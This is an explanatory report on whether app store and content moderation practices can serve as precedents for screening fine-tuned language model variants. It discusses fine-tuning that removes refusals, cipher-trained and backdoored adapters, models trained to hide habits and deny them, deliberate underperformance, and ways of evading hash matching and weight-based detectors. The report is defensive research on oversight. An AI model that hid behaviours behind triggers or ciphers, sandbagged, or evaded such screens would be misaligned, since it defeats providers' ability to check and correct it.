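# App store review and content moderation as precedents for reviewing AI model variants

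## How large-scale review works, and what a model variant is

In app store review and content moderation, companies check very large numbers of items made by other people. Apple and Google run the main phone app stores and examine each app before listing it. Moderators at social platforms such as Facebook and YouTube decide which posts and videos may stay up. Companies that offer language models, the systems behind chatbots, now face a comparable task. Many let customers adapt a model, and each adaptation produces a variant, a slightly different system whose behavior someone may have to check. How far the older practices apply to variants depends on how those practices work and what a variant is.

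### The sequence of review

App stores and platforms follow roughly the same steps. Someone submits an item, such as an app, an update, a video or a comment. Software then passes it, blocks it or sends it to a person for a closer look, a step called triage. Once an item is published, the company monitors it, users and outsiders report problems, and the company removes the item if it finds that it breaks the rules. Whoever submitted a rejected or removed item can usually appeal, and a further review then upholds or reverses the decision.

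According to Apple's *DSA Transparency Report* (2025), which the European Union's Digital Services Act requires it to publish, every app and update goes through automated review and then human review before publication. Afterwards, software keeps looking for malware, apps that change their function after approval, and complaints in user reviews. A specialist decides what to do about anything the software flags. In the first half of 2025, people in the EU sent Apple 2,120 notices of allegedly illegal content, and Apple acted on 496 of them, with a median delay of four days.

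The precedents differ mainly in whether they review items before or after release. App stores practise pre-release review, which means they check an item before any user can reach it. Social platforms may compare an upload with known illegal material within seconds, but they publish most posts at once and look more closely only if software or a user flags them later. This difference is reasonable because a comment on tonight's match loses most of its value by tomorrow, whereas an app can wait a day, and a malicious app can do more harm to a phone than a comment can.

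Volume also matters, even within one company. Apple's store carries ratings and reviews written by users, which arrive in far larger numbers than apps. In the same six months, in the EU alone, Apple removed 48,205 apps, 37,406 of them in a clean-up of outdated apps. It also removed 8,664,817 ratings and reviews, some before publication and some after, and software found and removed about 82% of these on its own. Apple can afford to have a person look at every app, but evidently it either cannot afford to do the same for ratings and reviews or does not think it worth the money.

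Any such system makes two kinds of error. A wrongful block is an acceptable item that review rejects or removes (a false positive), and a missed item is an unacceptable one that review lets through (a false negative). The number of each depends partly on the base rate, the share of submitted items that are unacceptable. Prevalence is the share of released items, or of what users see, that breaks the rules, and companies estimate it from a random sample. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 submissions break the rules and that review stops 15 of them and nothing else. The base rate is then 2%, and the prevalence among the 985 released items is about 0.5%. Another common figure, the reversal rate, is the share of appealed decisions that the company overturns. Because it leaves out decisions that nobody appealed, it can be well above or below the true rate of wrongful blocks.

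### Weights, base models and adapters

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next short piece, called a token. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, set during training. In training, a computer compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, repeating this many millions of times. A person can learn almost nothing by reading the resulting file, so finding out how a model will answer a question generally requires asking it.

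A base model, in this report, is the shared model from which a provider's variants start. Researchers often reserve the term for a model that has had no safety training, but the base models discussed here normally refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a bomb. Fine-tuning is further training of a base model on a smaller set of examples. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a paper on protecting models that write code, describes a typical arrangement. The customer submits pairs of instructions and desired responses. The provider formats each pair as a conversation and trains the model to reproduce only the response, even if what the customer wrote there conflicts with the base model's safety training.

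Fine-tuning can change all of a model's weights, but training an adapter takes less computing power and leaves them unchanged. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, trained separately, that changes a base model's behaviour when loaded with it. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. For example, if a layer's weights form a grid W of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, or about 16.8 million, LoRA freezes W and trains two thin grids, B with 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, so the adapted layer can use W + BA in place of W. The two thin grids hold 65,536 numbers, 0.4% as many as W.

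Whether personal models are affordable depends on this saving. An adapter that covers 128 such grids holds about 8.4 million numbers and takes up about 17 megabytes, while a full copy of a model with eight billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at the same precision. A million adapters would therefore need about 17 terabytes of storage, and a million full copies nearly a thousand times as much. Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, expect methods of this kind to become essential as demand for personalised models grows. A model variant is a base model that further training has changed, whether its owner stores the change as an adapter or as a full copy.

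Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals unintentionally. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, first reported that harmless, commonly used training data could do this, though to a lesser extent than harmful data. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. This report uses "refusal loss" to mean that a variant answers harmful requests that its base model refuses. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, fine-tuned four newer open models on harmless material in up to five subjects, for 16 combinations of model and subject. Fifteen of the 16 variants refused fewer harmful requests than before. Training on mathematics lowered the refusal rate by at most 5.6 percentage points. Training on programming lowered it by 0.3 points in one model and by 64.5 points in another, from 78% to 14%.

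That study is a company's preprint that used small models and a single training run per combination, and results can vary from run to run. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated the same fine-tuning with different random seeds and in the worst case got harmfulness scores ranging from 0.73 to 0.82. A nine-point spread cannot account for a 64-point fall, and in their experiments too, every variant trained on ordinary data was more harmful than its base model. When they trained one model on its own answers to the same questions, harmfulness rose far less, which suggests that the cause is new content in the training data rather than the mechanics of fine-tuning. Reviewers therefore cannot assume that a variant is safe because its training data was clean.

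### Three settings

Variants differ a good deal in who trains them, who holds them, who can use them and what a reviewer can do.

A personal adapter belongs to one user. The provider trains it from that user's history or stated preferences and keeps it on its own servers. *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (2026) recommends that only that user's sessions have access to the adapter, that the user be able to inspect or delete it, and that the system permit a non-personalised fallback. Fallback means serving the unmodified base model in place of a variant that fails, and it will matter a great deal for review.

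In the second setting, a customer, often a business, makes a fine-tune through a company's service. OpenAI already offered this for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains and hosts the result, and the customer may then offer it to thousands of people. The provider has to consider hostile customers as well as careless ones. Fraser and colleagues cite an experiment in which 340 adversarial examples were enough to remove GPT-4's safeguards. They note that OpenAI screens uploaded data for explicitly harmful examples, but that harmless-looking data gets past such a filter. Personal adapters and customer fine-tunes are both hosted variants, meaning that they stay on the provider's servers and people can use them only through its service.

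A public variant is one that somebody has uploaded to a model hub, a site where users upload and download models. Civitai is a hub for image generators. Hugging Face is the largest hub. Observer's *Why Clément Delangue Sold Hugging Face to Nvidia After Turning It Down* (2026) describes it as a hosting platform like GitHub, where programmers share code, and says it does not train models itself. The hub receives a finished file and may never see the training data. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) treats this as a supply-chain risk, since an organisation can pick up a stranger's fine-tune without repeating the base model's safety training. Some of the public variants it selected for study came from makers who had removed the refusals on purpose. Hubs also tend to publish first and review later, as platforms do. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, report that a model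 built from posts on a notorious message board was online for at least three days before Hugging Face blocked access.

| Setting | Source of the training data | Who holds the weights | Who uses the variant | Remedy for a missed item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal adapter | One user's history and preferences | The provider | That user | Switch it off and serve the base model |
| Customer's fine-tune | The customer's upload | The provider | The customer and its users | Switch it off, perhaps breaking the customer's product |
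| Public variant | Whatever the uploader chose | Anyone who downloads it | Anyone | Delist it; downloaded copies remain |

Outsiders can count model variants only on hubs such as Hugging Face. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found 1.86 million models there. The figure was more than 3 million on 3 September 2026, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), in which NVIDIA's chief executive announced the purchase of the hub. These totals include image models, original base models and many compressed copies, so they overstate the number of language model variants with distinct behaviour. One IBM model in the 2025 study had 146 descendants over five generations, including fine-tunes of fine-tunes, but 13 of its 18 direct descendants were only compressed versions.

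Still, a single family can be large. In an August 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in a statement to Fortune (2026), perhaps because it counts copies kept elsewhere. About a third of the models that Laufer and colleagues indexed had no model card, the page on which a developer describes what a model is for, so a reviewer would often find nothing to read about a model.

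### The argument from precedent

App stores and platforms review millions of items and continue to function. The case for reviewing model variants in the same way depends on five premises.

1. A company can screen items cheaply, so that the cost per item stays small even when the items number in the millions.
2. People can judge the hard cases that software leaves over.
3. Wrongful blocks come to light, because someone notices them and complains.
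4. The company can find missed items after release and withdraw them.
5. Someone with power over the process has a reason to keep errors low.

If all five hold for variants, a provider can release millions of them under review and expect a tolerable number of mistakes. Each of the five is a matter of degree, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Social platforms let bad posts through every hour, but they can manage this because they can take posts down. App stores hold each item for review before release, so they depend more on their screening and their reviewers. A company that could not withdraw items after release would have to catch nearly all the bad ones beforehand.

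Each premise holds less well for model weights. Cheap screening means sending a variant a set of test requests and scoring the replies, and the score depends heavily on the set. One of the medical variants that Seth and colleagues made refused 79.5% of the requests in one standard test and 22.1% in another. Human judgement is harder to apply to a variant than to a video, which a moderator can watch to the end, because a variant has no fixed content and nobody can read everything it might write.

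A developer whose app Apple wrongly rejects knows it the same day and may be losing income. A user whose personal adapter is wrongly blocked and silently replaced with the base model might notice only that the replies are slightly less apt. A provider can easily withdraw a variant it hosts, but withdrawing a public one is nearly impossible after the first download. The provider's incentives are harder to infer from the setting. Wrongly approving a variant and wrongly blocking one would both harm the provider to some degree, but only the first can produce an unsafe reply that ends up in a newspaper.

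Gorwa and Veale object more generally that a model is a tool as well as content, so the trade-offs familiar from content moderation do not cover it. A harmful image may distress the people who see it, while a model that makes such images can feed an automated system that spreads them without limit. This is a strong objection to the comparison with social platforms, but a weaker one to the comparison with app stores, which have always reviewed tools. Apple approves browsers and messaging apps without trying to foresee every use, even though criminals can use them. But an app reviewer has the developer's statement of what the app is for and screens to try out, while an adapter that a provider has trained on one person's chat history comes with neither.

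### An example fleet

A hypothetical provider with one base model and a million users illustrates these premises. Each user has one personal adapter, which the provider has trained and keeps on its own servers. The provider can test an adapter before switching it on, withdraw it at any time, and fall back on the base model. Two percent of the variants (20,000) are unsafe, meaning that their refusal loss exceeds a limit the provider has set. The other 980,000 are acceptable. The provider does not know in advance which variants are unsafe.

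The 2% figure was chosen for easy arithmetic and is not based on a measurement. The real share would depend on how large a drop in refusals the provider allowed. In Seth and colleagues' results, 15 of 16 variants would fail if any drop counted, 10 would fail with a limit of 20 points, and one would fail with a limit of 50. Those variants were trained on a whole subject such as law or programming, and an adapter trained on one person's tastes may or may not shift the base model less. The figure of one million counts each adapter once. If the provider retrained every adapter monthly, it would have twelve million submissions a year to check, and at the same base rate 240,000 of them would be unsafe.

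## Automated screening before release

The argument from precedent depends on screening being cheap. On social platforms, software decides many cases without human review, and at Apple it helps human reviewers focus their checks. Cost is a problem for variants in a way it is not for apps, because a store checks an app once for what may be thousands of users, while a personal adapter has one user, whose subscription has to pay for the whole check.

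### What the app stores automate

Google's screening starts before a developer submits an app. Google's account of app safety in 2025 describes a programming tool that gives developers policy feedback as they write code. Further checks then look for common grounds for rejection, such as a broken link to a privacy policy. Google also verifies developers' identities, which makes it harder for repeat offenders to hide. It runs more than 10,000 safety checks on each app it publishes and continues checking after publication. In 2025 it kept more than 1.75 million apps out of the store for breaking its policies.

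Many such checks can be simple because an app comes with declarations. An Android app has to list the permissions it requests, so software can compare the list with the app's purpose. Google reports that it prevented more than 255,000 apps from getting excessive access to sensitive data. An adapter file is a block of numbers with no comparable declaration, such as one stating that the adapted model will answer questions about explosives.

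Apple received 9.1 million submissions in 2025 and rejected more than 2 million of them, according to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026). It rejected over 371,000 submissions as copies, spam or otherwise misleading. Apple's software helps reviewers find copies by measuring how similar an app is to others, and it flags suspect changes in updates. Comparing an update with the previous version saves work because a reviewer can concentrate on what has changed. This method should suit model variants well, because the base model is in effect the previous version and the adapter is the change.

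Neither company's account includes an error rate for the software. In its EU transparency report, Apple argues that error rates "do not apply" to the tools that flag user reviews, because people make the decisions. But software removes most of the offending ratings and reviews on its own, and those decisions have an error rate. A tool that only flags items for a person can also miss some, and the person may never see them. The app stores show that a company can run automated checks on millions of items, but they offer a provider of variants little evidence of how accurate such checks are.

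### Hash matching and classifiers

Social platforms use one technique for files they have seen before and another for new material. The first, hash matching, computes a short code, called a hash, from each upload and compares it with the hashes of files already judged illegal. Changing a single bit of a file completely changes an ordinary cryptographic hash, so matching with this kind of hash finds only exact copies.

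For images, platforms use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when somebody resizes or recompresses a picture. In a simple version, the software shrinks the picture to a grey grid 9 squares wide and 8 high. In each row it compares every square with its right-hand neighbour and writes 1 if the left one is brighter and 0 if not. Eight comparisons in each of eight rows give a 64-bit code. If the codes of two pictures differ in only a few bits, the software treats them as the same picture. The comparison takes very little computation and seldom raises a false alarm, but it cannot recognise a picture that is not already on the platform's list.

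For new material, platforms use classifiers, which are models trained on many examples that people have labelled as acceptable or not. A classifier gives each new item a score, say between 0 and 1, with higher scores for items more likely to be unacceptable. The platform chooses the thresholds, and might remove everything above 0.98, publish everything below 0.6, and send the rest to moderators. Lowering the upper threshold automatically removes more bad items, but also more good ones. No setting avoids both errors unless the classifier separates the two groups perfectly.

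### Why a list of known files is little use for variants

Hash matching works on platforms because people repeatedly share the same illegal files. Personal adapters don't recur like this, because each is trained on one person's history. A provider with a million users therefore has a million files that nobody has seen before, and retraining them creates a million more.

An uploader who wants to reuse a banned adapter can change its hash without changing its behaviour. An adapter consists of two thin matrices, B and A, and affects the model only through their product, BA. Doubling every number in B and halving every number in A leaves the product and the model's answers unchanged, but it changes nearly every number in the file and therefore the hash. Adding a little random noise to the weights also changes the hash, and the answers stay almost the same.

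A perceptual hash for weights would have to depend on the product BA and tolerate small changes in it. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute come close to building one in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*. They look for adapters that make image generators produce child sexual abuse material, and they point out that perceptual hashing cannot flag newly generated images. The fingerprint they compute from an adapter's weights survives rescaling and added noise, but they use it as a classifier, to recognise what kind of subject the adapter has learned, so it can misclassify adapters.

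Exact hashes still have minor uses. A hub can block a second upload of a file it has removed, and a provider can confirm that the adapter it is serving is the one it tested.

### Four screens for a variant

A reviewer can examine the data behind a variant, the record of its origin, its answers to test prompts, or its weights.

Screening the training data means running a content classifier over every example before training starts. This is practical for a provider that does the training, because it already has the examples and classifying a text takes much less compute than generating one. Hubs can seldom do this because they rarely have the original data, as noted in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026). For personal adapters, screening also means scanning private conversations. The larger problem is that training on harmless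 data can also weaken a model's refusals, and a filter for harmful content won't detect that risk.

A hostile customer can try to hide harmful training examples from reviewers by writing them in a cipher. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes nine models trained this way, first on harmless data and then on encrypted requests and replies. A reviewer who read all the training data might have found nothing to object to. The models answered harmful requests in cipher but behaved normally in plain English.

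A variant's declared lineage is the record of its base model and training. Reading it takes almost no effort, but its value depends entirely on whoever filled it in. Africa and colleagues collected the records of 63,288 image adapters on a large hub. They could identify the base model's family for 98% of the adapters, but only 21% had detailed training records. Another 45% had records of little more than the base model, the length of training and one trigger word. Among the 13,224 adapters with full records, 22 combined a rare trigger word with training meant to keep the model's ordinary behaviour unchanged, which is a known way to hide a behaviour. Someone who wanted to do this would presumably delete the record first, so the count is weak evidence of how common hiding is.

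A provider that trains its own adapters can trust their lineage but learns less from it, because all one million variants have the same parent and training method. They differ in subject matter, and the worst case in Seth and colleagues' results came from training on programming. If that pattern held for personal adapters, the provider could test the adapters of users who program more thoroughly than the rest. Sixteen variants are weak evidence for such a rule, but using it to decide what to test first would do little harm if it proved wrong.

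The most direct way to screen a variant is to test its answers. The reviewer sends it a set of harmful requests, has another model score the replies, and compares the scores with the base model's. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) used 1,523 prompts from four standard tests, sorted into 13 categories such as fraud and cyberattacks. A judge model scored each reply from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). They measured the change in each category by subtracting the base model's average score from the variant's. They counted a rise of 0.08 as slightly riskier and one of 0.60 as substantially riskier.

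At that rate, one million variants would require more than 1.5 billion replies, each of which the judge must also read. If a user sends ten messages a day, testing that user's adapter once would take as many replies as five months of use. If the provider retrained the adapter monthly, it would spend about five times as much on generating test replies as on serving the user. The provider will therefore have to use fewer prompts and accept a less certain result.

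Tests also miss any behaviour their prompts do not elicit. Testers using plain-English prompts would find nothing wrong with Shenoy and colleagues' nine models. An adapter with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, passes unless the tester uses that trigger. For some material, the test itself may be a crime, which is why Africa and colleagues wanted a method that generates no images.

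Automated judges also make mistakes. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) made some adapters by a crude method that left the model able to produce only repeated fragments, which the safety classifier marked as unsafe. An automated comparison with the base model would have shown a large drop in refusals, even though the adapted model could not give useful help with any request.

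### Reading the weight changes

The fourth screen needs only the adapter file and some linear algebra. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, splits the product BA into a sum of simple parts:

BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each part, v is a pattern in the input, u is the direction the adapter pushes the output when that pattern is present, and σ is the strength of the push. The parts are ordered from strongest to weakest, so u₁ is the direction of the adapter's strongest effect.

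Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use mainly the strengths of the parts. A backdoor often links one trigger to one response, which tends to concentrate the change in a single strong part. They computed five statistics for each of four weight grids in one layer and trained a simple classifier on the resulting 20 numbers. For each of three small language models, they calibrated the classifier on 400 clean adapters and 100 with backdoors, then tested it on 50 of each and found no errors.

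That result is impressive, but it is limited evidence about the detector's false alarm rate. A detector that wrongly flagged 6% of clean adapters would still get through a test of 50 without a false alarm about one time in twenty. The researchers also assume that attackers do not adapt to the detector, and they tested attacks with only two kinds of trigger.

Africa and colleagues, who use the direction u₁, trained 957 harmless image adapters as stand-ins for the illegal material they could not study. The adapters' subjects fell into seven categories, including birds, textures and faces of different ages. A classifier that used only the adapters' weights distinguished the categories with an AUROC of 0.976. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a random member of a category above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The age detector gave suitably uncertain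 scores to 627 adapters unrelated to age and misclassified none of them with confidence. When the researchers hid the subject's age behind a trigger word, the AUROC for age fell from 1.00 to 0.83. They report that two other evasion methods worked moderately well, but withhold the details. Each base model also needs its own detector.

Paul's study is closer to refusal loss, but it covers only 38 adapters for one small language model. He trained some of them to prefer harmful answers. Across 24 of the adapters, the detector's score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the share of harmful requests that the adapter answered. But the detector failed completely on adapters made by a different method, rating all of them healthier than every harmful adapter of the kind it was trained on. A hub receives files made by many methods, so it could hardly rely on this detector. The failure matters less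 to a provider that trains all its adapters by one method. Such a provider would still have another problem, because the detector also flagged adapters trained to be unhelpful, which answered only slightly more harmful requests than healthy ones did.

These studies all looked for something a researcher had deliberately put into the adapter. A user's adapter is more likely to remove a model's refusals by accident, and there may be no single strong direction to find.

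### Asking the variant about its own change

A newer method combines the weights with questioning. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter that, when added to a fine-tuned model, makes the model answer questions about how it differs from its base. Training the adapter requires many fine-tuned models whose changes the researchers already know. It then works on other variants of the same base model, so the provider needs to train it only once.

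Shenoy and colleagues extended this to more varied behaviour and called the result an introspection adapter. They tested it on 56 models that other researchers had trained to hide a troubling habit and deny having it. An automated investigator using the adapter, with ten guesses per model, identified the habit in 59% of attempts, against 53% with the next-best tool. On the nine cipher models, a summary of the adapter's output included the hidden behaviour among its top five guesses 57.8% of the time, although neither the training data nor plain-English tests would have exposed it.

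False reports are a problem. In another test, for deliberate underperformance, the adapter produced confessions in 33.0% of replies from two models that underperformed on purpose and in 15.8% of replies from comparable models that did not. A provider that acted on single replies would wrongly flag many variants.

Yoshida and colleagues were the first of these groups to study accidental change, which matters most for personal adapters. They downloaded 213 adapters for two base models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, from Hugging Face. The adapters had been trained for tasks not necessarily related to safety auditing. The researchers measured every adapter's change with the 1,523 prompts and trained introspection adapters to report, for a given category, whether the variant had become safer, riskier or neither. They kept about a tenth of the adapters for the final test and let no uploader's work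 appear in both the training and test sets. Their own design processes the base model's signal and the fine-tuning's contribution separately, whereas earlier designs added them together.

| Test condition | Qwen: introspection | Qwen: commonest label | Gemma: introspection | Gemma: commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New adapters, familiar categories | 72.6% | 64.6% | 60.6% | 53.7% |
| New adapters, new categories | 56.3% | 48.4% | 51.9% | 51.0% |

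The table gives the share of correct answers. The "commonest label" columns show the score from giving every variant the most common label, which is useless for screening. Introspection scores seven or eight points higher than this rule in familiar categories, but barely higher for Gemma in new categories. When asked directly, without an introspection adapter, the fine-tuned models were correct 12.9% and 29.4% of the time in familiar categories, worse than picking one of the three labels at random.

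Yoshida and colleagues propose the method as a low-compute first pass before full testing. It needs 13 short answers per variant instead of 1,523 long ones. But a first pass is useful only if most of the variants it clears are safe, and an overall accuracy of 60% to 73% gives little reason to expect that. An ordinary classifier they trained on the models' internal signals did about as well, and they concede that introspection has no clear practical advantage judging by accuracy alone. Unlike the classifier, introspection produces a written account of the change, which could help a person who has to decide about a flagged variant.

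### File scanning on model hubs

Model hubs already screen uploads automatically on a large scale, but for a different danger, malicious code. Hugging Face's documentation explains that some model file formats, notably pickle, can run code when opened. An attacker can use such a file to take over the computer of anyone who loads it. Hugging Face therefore scans public files with its own tools and those of outside security companies.

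Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by 1 April 2025 one of these scanners had examined 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and had identified 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. The company treats any ability to run code as unsafe, whatever the uploader's intention, because attackers can disguise harmful code as harmless. In October 2025 VirusTotal (2025) announced that its scan results would appear beside files on the hub.

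The scanners miss some malicious models and also flag harmless ones. The security company JFrog analysed the models that the hub marked as unsafe because of pickle scanning and concluded that more than 96% were false alarms. JFrog blames crude rules, such as flagging every use of a common programming function that many legitimate models need. More than 28,000 other models were labelled "suspicious", including one with three million downloads a month, and JFrog argues that users have learned to ignore the label.

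It also describes a model marked as safe that fetched a second, malicious model when loaded. In an earlier comparison, Protect AI found 3,354 models able to run code and reported that the hub's own scans had left 1,347 of them unmarked. Neither estimate is independent, because both companies have products to sell and each was describing the failings of someone else's scanner.

Even a perfect file scanner would not detect refusal loss. An adapter that makes a model answer every request for a bomb recipe contains ordinary numbers and no hidden code, so it will pass. The hubs' experience is better evidence that scanning millions of model files is affordable, and that a label loses its effect after too many false alarms.

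### What a flag is worth

Suppose the hypothetical provider has a screen that catches 90% of unsafe variants and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable ones. Both figures are assumptions, and are generous by the standard of the studies above. Of the 20,000 unsafe variants in the fleet of one million, the screen catches 18,000 and misses 2,000. It also flags 1% of the other 980,000, which is 9,800. The provider gets 27,800 flags in total, of which about 65% are correct.

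In general, if p is the base rate, c the share of unsafe variants that the screen catches, and f the share of acceptable ones that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f).

With the same screen and a base rate of 0.1%, only 1,000 variants are unsafe and the result is very different.

| | 2% unsafe | 0.1% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe variants caught | 18,000 | 900 |
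| Unsafe variants missed | 2,000 | 100 |
| Acceptable variants flagged | 9,800 | 9,990 |
| All flags | 27,800 | 10,890 |
| Share of flags that are right | 65% | 8% |

The number of false alarms barely changes, because nearly all variants are acceptable at either base rate. But at the lower rate, the provider would wrongly flag eleven users for every unsafe variant it caught. When safer training makes unsafe variants rarer, each flag is less likely to be correct.

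Apple's task is easier because violations are common among its submissions. It rejected about 22% of them in 2025, and if that were the true base rate, 96% of this screen's flags would be correct. The rejection rate is only a rough guide because it covers every kind of violation and includes any wrongful rejections, but a flagged app probably does break a rule. Malicious models seem to be much rarer on model hubs. If about one model in 2,200 were malicious, 96% of this screen's flags would be false alarms, so JFrog's figure does not necessarily mean that the hub scanners are especially bad.

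The calculation is also sensitive to the false alarm rate, f, which small studies measure least accurately. The test on 50 clean adapters could not rule out a rate of 6% with any confidence. At that rate and the 2% base rate, screening the fleet would produce 58,800 false alarms, and only 23% of flags would be correct.

Adding a second screen helps, but the provider has to choose which error to reduce. Suppose the second screen has the same error rates as the first and makes independent mistakes. If the provider blocks only variants that both screens flag, false alarms drop from 9,800 to 98, but misses rise from 2,000 to 3,800. If it acts on a flag from either screen, misses drop to 200, but false alarms rise to about 19,500. Real screens miss some of the same variants, as the cipher models show, so the true gain would be smaller. Africa and colleagues combined their weight fingerprint with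 a method that runs the model and reads its internal signals, and reached an AUROC of 0.993 to 0.995, compared with 0.976 and 0.986 for the two methods separately.

Retraining adds to the false alarms. If the provider retrained and screened every adapter monthly, and errors were independent from month to month, a user whose adapter was always acceptable would have an 11% chance of at least one wrongful flag within a year. A person or an automatic rule would then have to decide what happens to that user's adapter.

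## Human review: staff, minutes and what a person can see

Apple leaves decisions of that kind to people, who review every submission after software has checked it. What they add depends on how much time they have and what they notice that the software misses. Much of the public evidence on both comes from a lawsuit.

### Twelve minutes per app

In 2020 Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued Apple over its control of app distribution and payments on the iPhone. Internal documents made public in the 2021 trial showed that Apple received about 100,000 submissions a week and had 500 human reviewers, according to MacRumors' *Apple Rejected Approximately 35% of Apps Submitted to App Store*. If all 500 spent 40 hours a week on reviews, they would have an average of 12 minutes for each submission. The real average would be lower because of holidays, meetings and letters to developers.

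A software tool called Mercury first ran each app and recorded its battery use, the files it opened and its requests for the camera and microphone. Without running the app, it also checked details such as its size, keywords and description. A reviewer then took over, with two computers and several Apple devices for trying the app.

*Rule 52 Order After Trial on the Merits* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2021) explains that much malware reaches phones by posing as something else, such as a free copy of Microsoft Word. Human reviewers therefore check that an app matches its marketing description and that its permissions suit its purpose. A tic-tac-toe game that asks for health data may fail. The court found these checks straightforward for a person but beyond a computer. It also noted that offensiveness depends on context, since nudity may be appropriate in a medical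 app. The finding about computers rests on evidence from 2021, and a language model can now compare a description with a screenshot fairly well.

The court agreed with Epic that review was imperfect. Apple's former head of app review had testified that the error rate was around 15% in 2015, which the court called "relatively small". That figure did not separate wrongful blocks from missed items. At 100,000 submissions a week, a 15% rate would mean 15,000 wrong decisions a week. Both companies cited the share of apps that Apple rejected, but the court pointed out that this share does not measure errors, because a reviewer can reject an app for good or bad reasons.

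Reviewers also divide their time unevenly. Axios' *The Apple vs. Epic Games trial airs private emails* (2021) reports that Apple approved a school-shooting game in 2018, about two months after the massacre at Stoneman Douglas High School in Florida. An internal review found that the approval had taken less than 32 seconds. After a developer emailed a complaint and Apple's chief executive forwarded it, the company removed the game within 24 hours. A single case can't show how often this happened. Anyone who played the game for a minute would presumably have recognised the problem, so the mistake looks like one of attention rather than judgement.

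### The surge of 2026

At trial, Apple argued that full review might not scale to apps distributed outside its store, given how quickly developers expect an answer. The district court was not persuaded, because Apple already reviewed every app in its store. The court thought that extending review to other apps depended on how much money Apple would spend and how many reviewers it could find.

A surge in submissions has since tested this. AI tools now let people with little or no programming experience make an app by describing it, a practice known as vibe coding. The Information's *The Vibe Coding Effect?* (2026) cites the research firm Sensor Tower, which counted 235,800 new apps in Apple's store in the first quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. This figure covers only published apps, though some outlets reported it as a rise in submissions. By the end of June the total for the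 year was almost 560,000, according to TechSpot (2026), compared with about 600,000 in the whole of 2025.

The table shows what this does to the 12 minutes if the number of reviewers stays at 500.

| Period | Submissions a week | Most minutes per submission |
|---|---|---|
| Trial evidence, 2021 | 100,000 | 12 |
| 2024 | 149,000 | 8 |
| 2025 | 175,000 | 7 |
| Early 2026 | 200,000 | 6 |
| Twelve weeks to October 2026 | 378,000 | 3.2 |

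The 2024 figure comes from a yearly total of 7,771,599 submissions in Clubic's *L’App Store est-il en train de se faire dévorer*, and the 2025 figure comes from Apple's total of 9.1 million. Apple gave the last two figures, as weekly averages, to The Information and to Mobilegamer.biz (*App Store review times are being dragged down by a flood*, 2026).

The number of reviewers is the least certain figure in this calculation. Clubic reports that Apple had more than 500 in 2024. The German article *KI-App-Flut* divides the latest volume among just under 500, but takes that number from a developer's video that compiles figures Apple published at different times. If Apple has hired heavily since, reviewers have more time per submission than the table suggests. Apple would need 1,890 reviewers to spend 12 minutes on each of 378,000 submissions.

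Apple maintains that its process has "seamlessly scaled". *App Store sees 84% surge in new apps* (9to5Mac, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 Apple denied reviews were taking longer and said it processed 90% of submissions within 48 hours, with an average of 1.5 days. In October Apple again reported an average of 1.5 days, although volume had grown by 89%.

Developers report much longer waits. One who posted *“Waiting for Review” taking weeks recently?* (2026) on Apple's forum had submitted an app on 14 February and was still waiting on 12 March. Another, in the thread *Over a week waiting for app review*, put the usual wait at two to three weeks and accused Apple of misrepresenting it. The Ukrainian site dev.ua relays a Business Insider interview with a New Yorker who had been waiting about six weeks. The Next Web's *Vibe coding is flooding Apple’s App Store, and Apple is fighting back* (2026)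 reports delays of seven to more than 30 days in March.

Both accounts can be true. People who get an answer overnight seldom post about it. Even with an average of 1.5 days, up to one submission in 14 could take three weeks, which would be 27,000 submissions a week at the October volume. Apple also told Mobilegamer.biz that it prioritizes updates to existing apps, so the long waits fall mainly on new ones. One studio with a five-year-old game had noticed no change in how long its updates took.

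Even so, Apple's own figures make "seamlessly" hard to accept. At the trial, Apple claimed to complete 96% of reviews within 24 hours. One app maker's testimony suggested that Apple's statistics were skewed, but if the claim was right, review has become much slower. Several studios told Mobilegamer.biz that Google's review times had not changed. Google had approved five of one studio's apps within 24 hours, while the same apps had been waiting at Apple for more than a week. However, these studios were anonymous and had chosen to complain, and Google may have faced a smaller surge.

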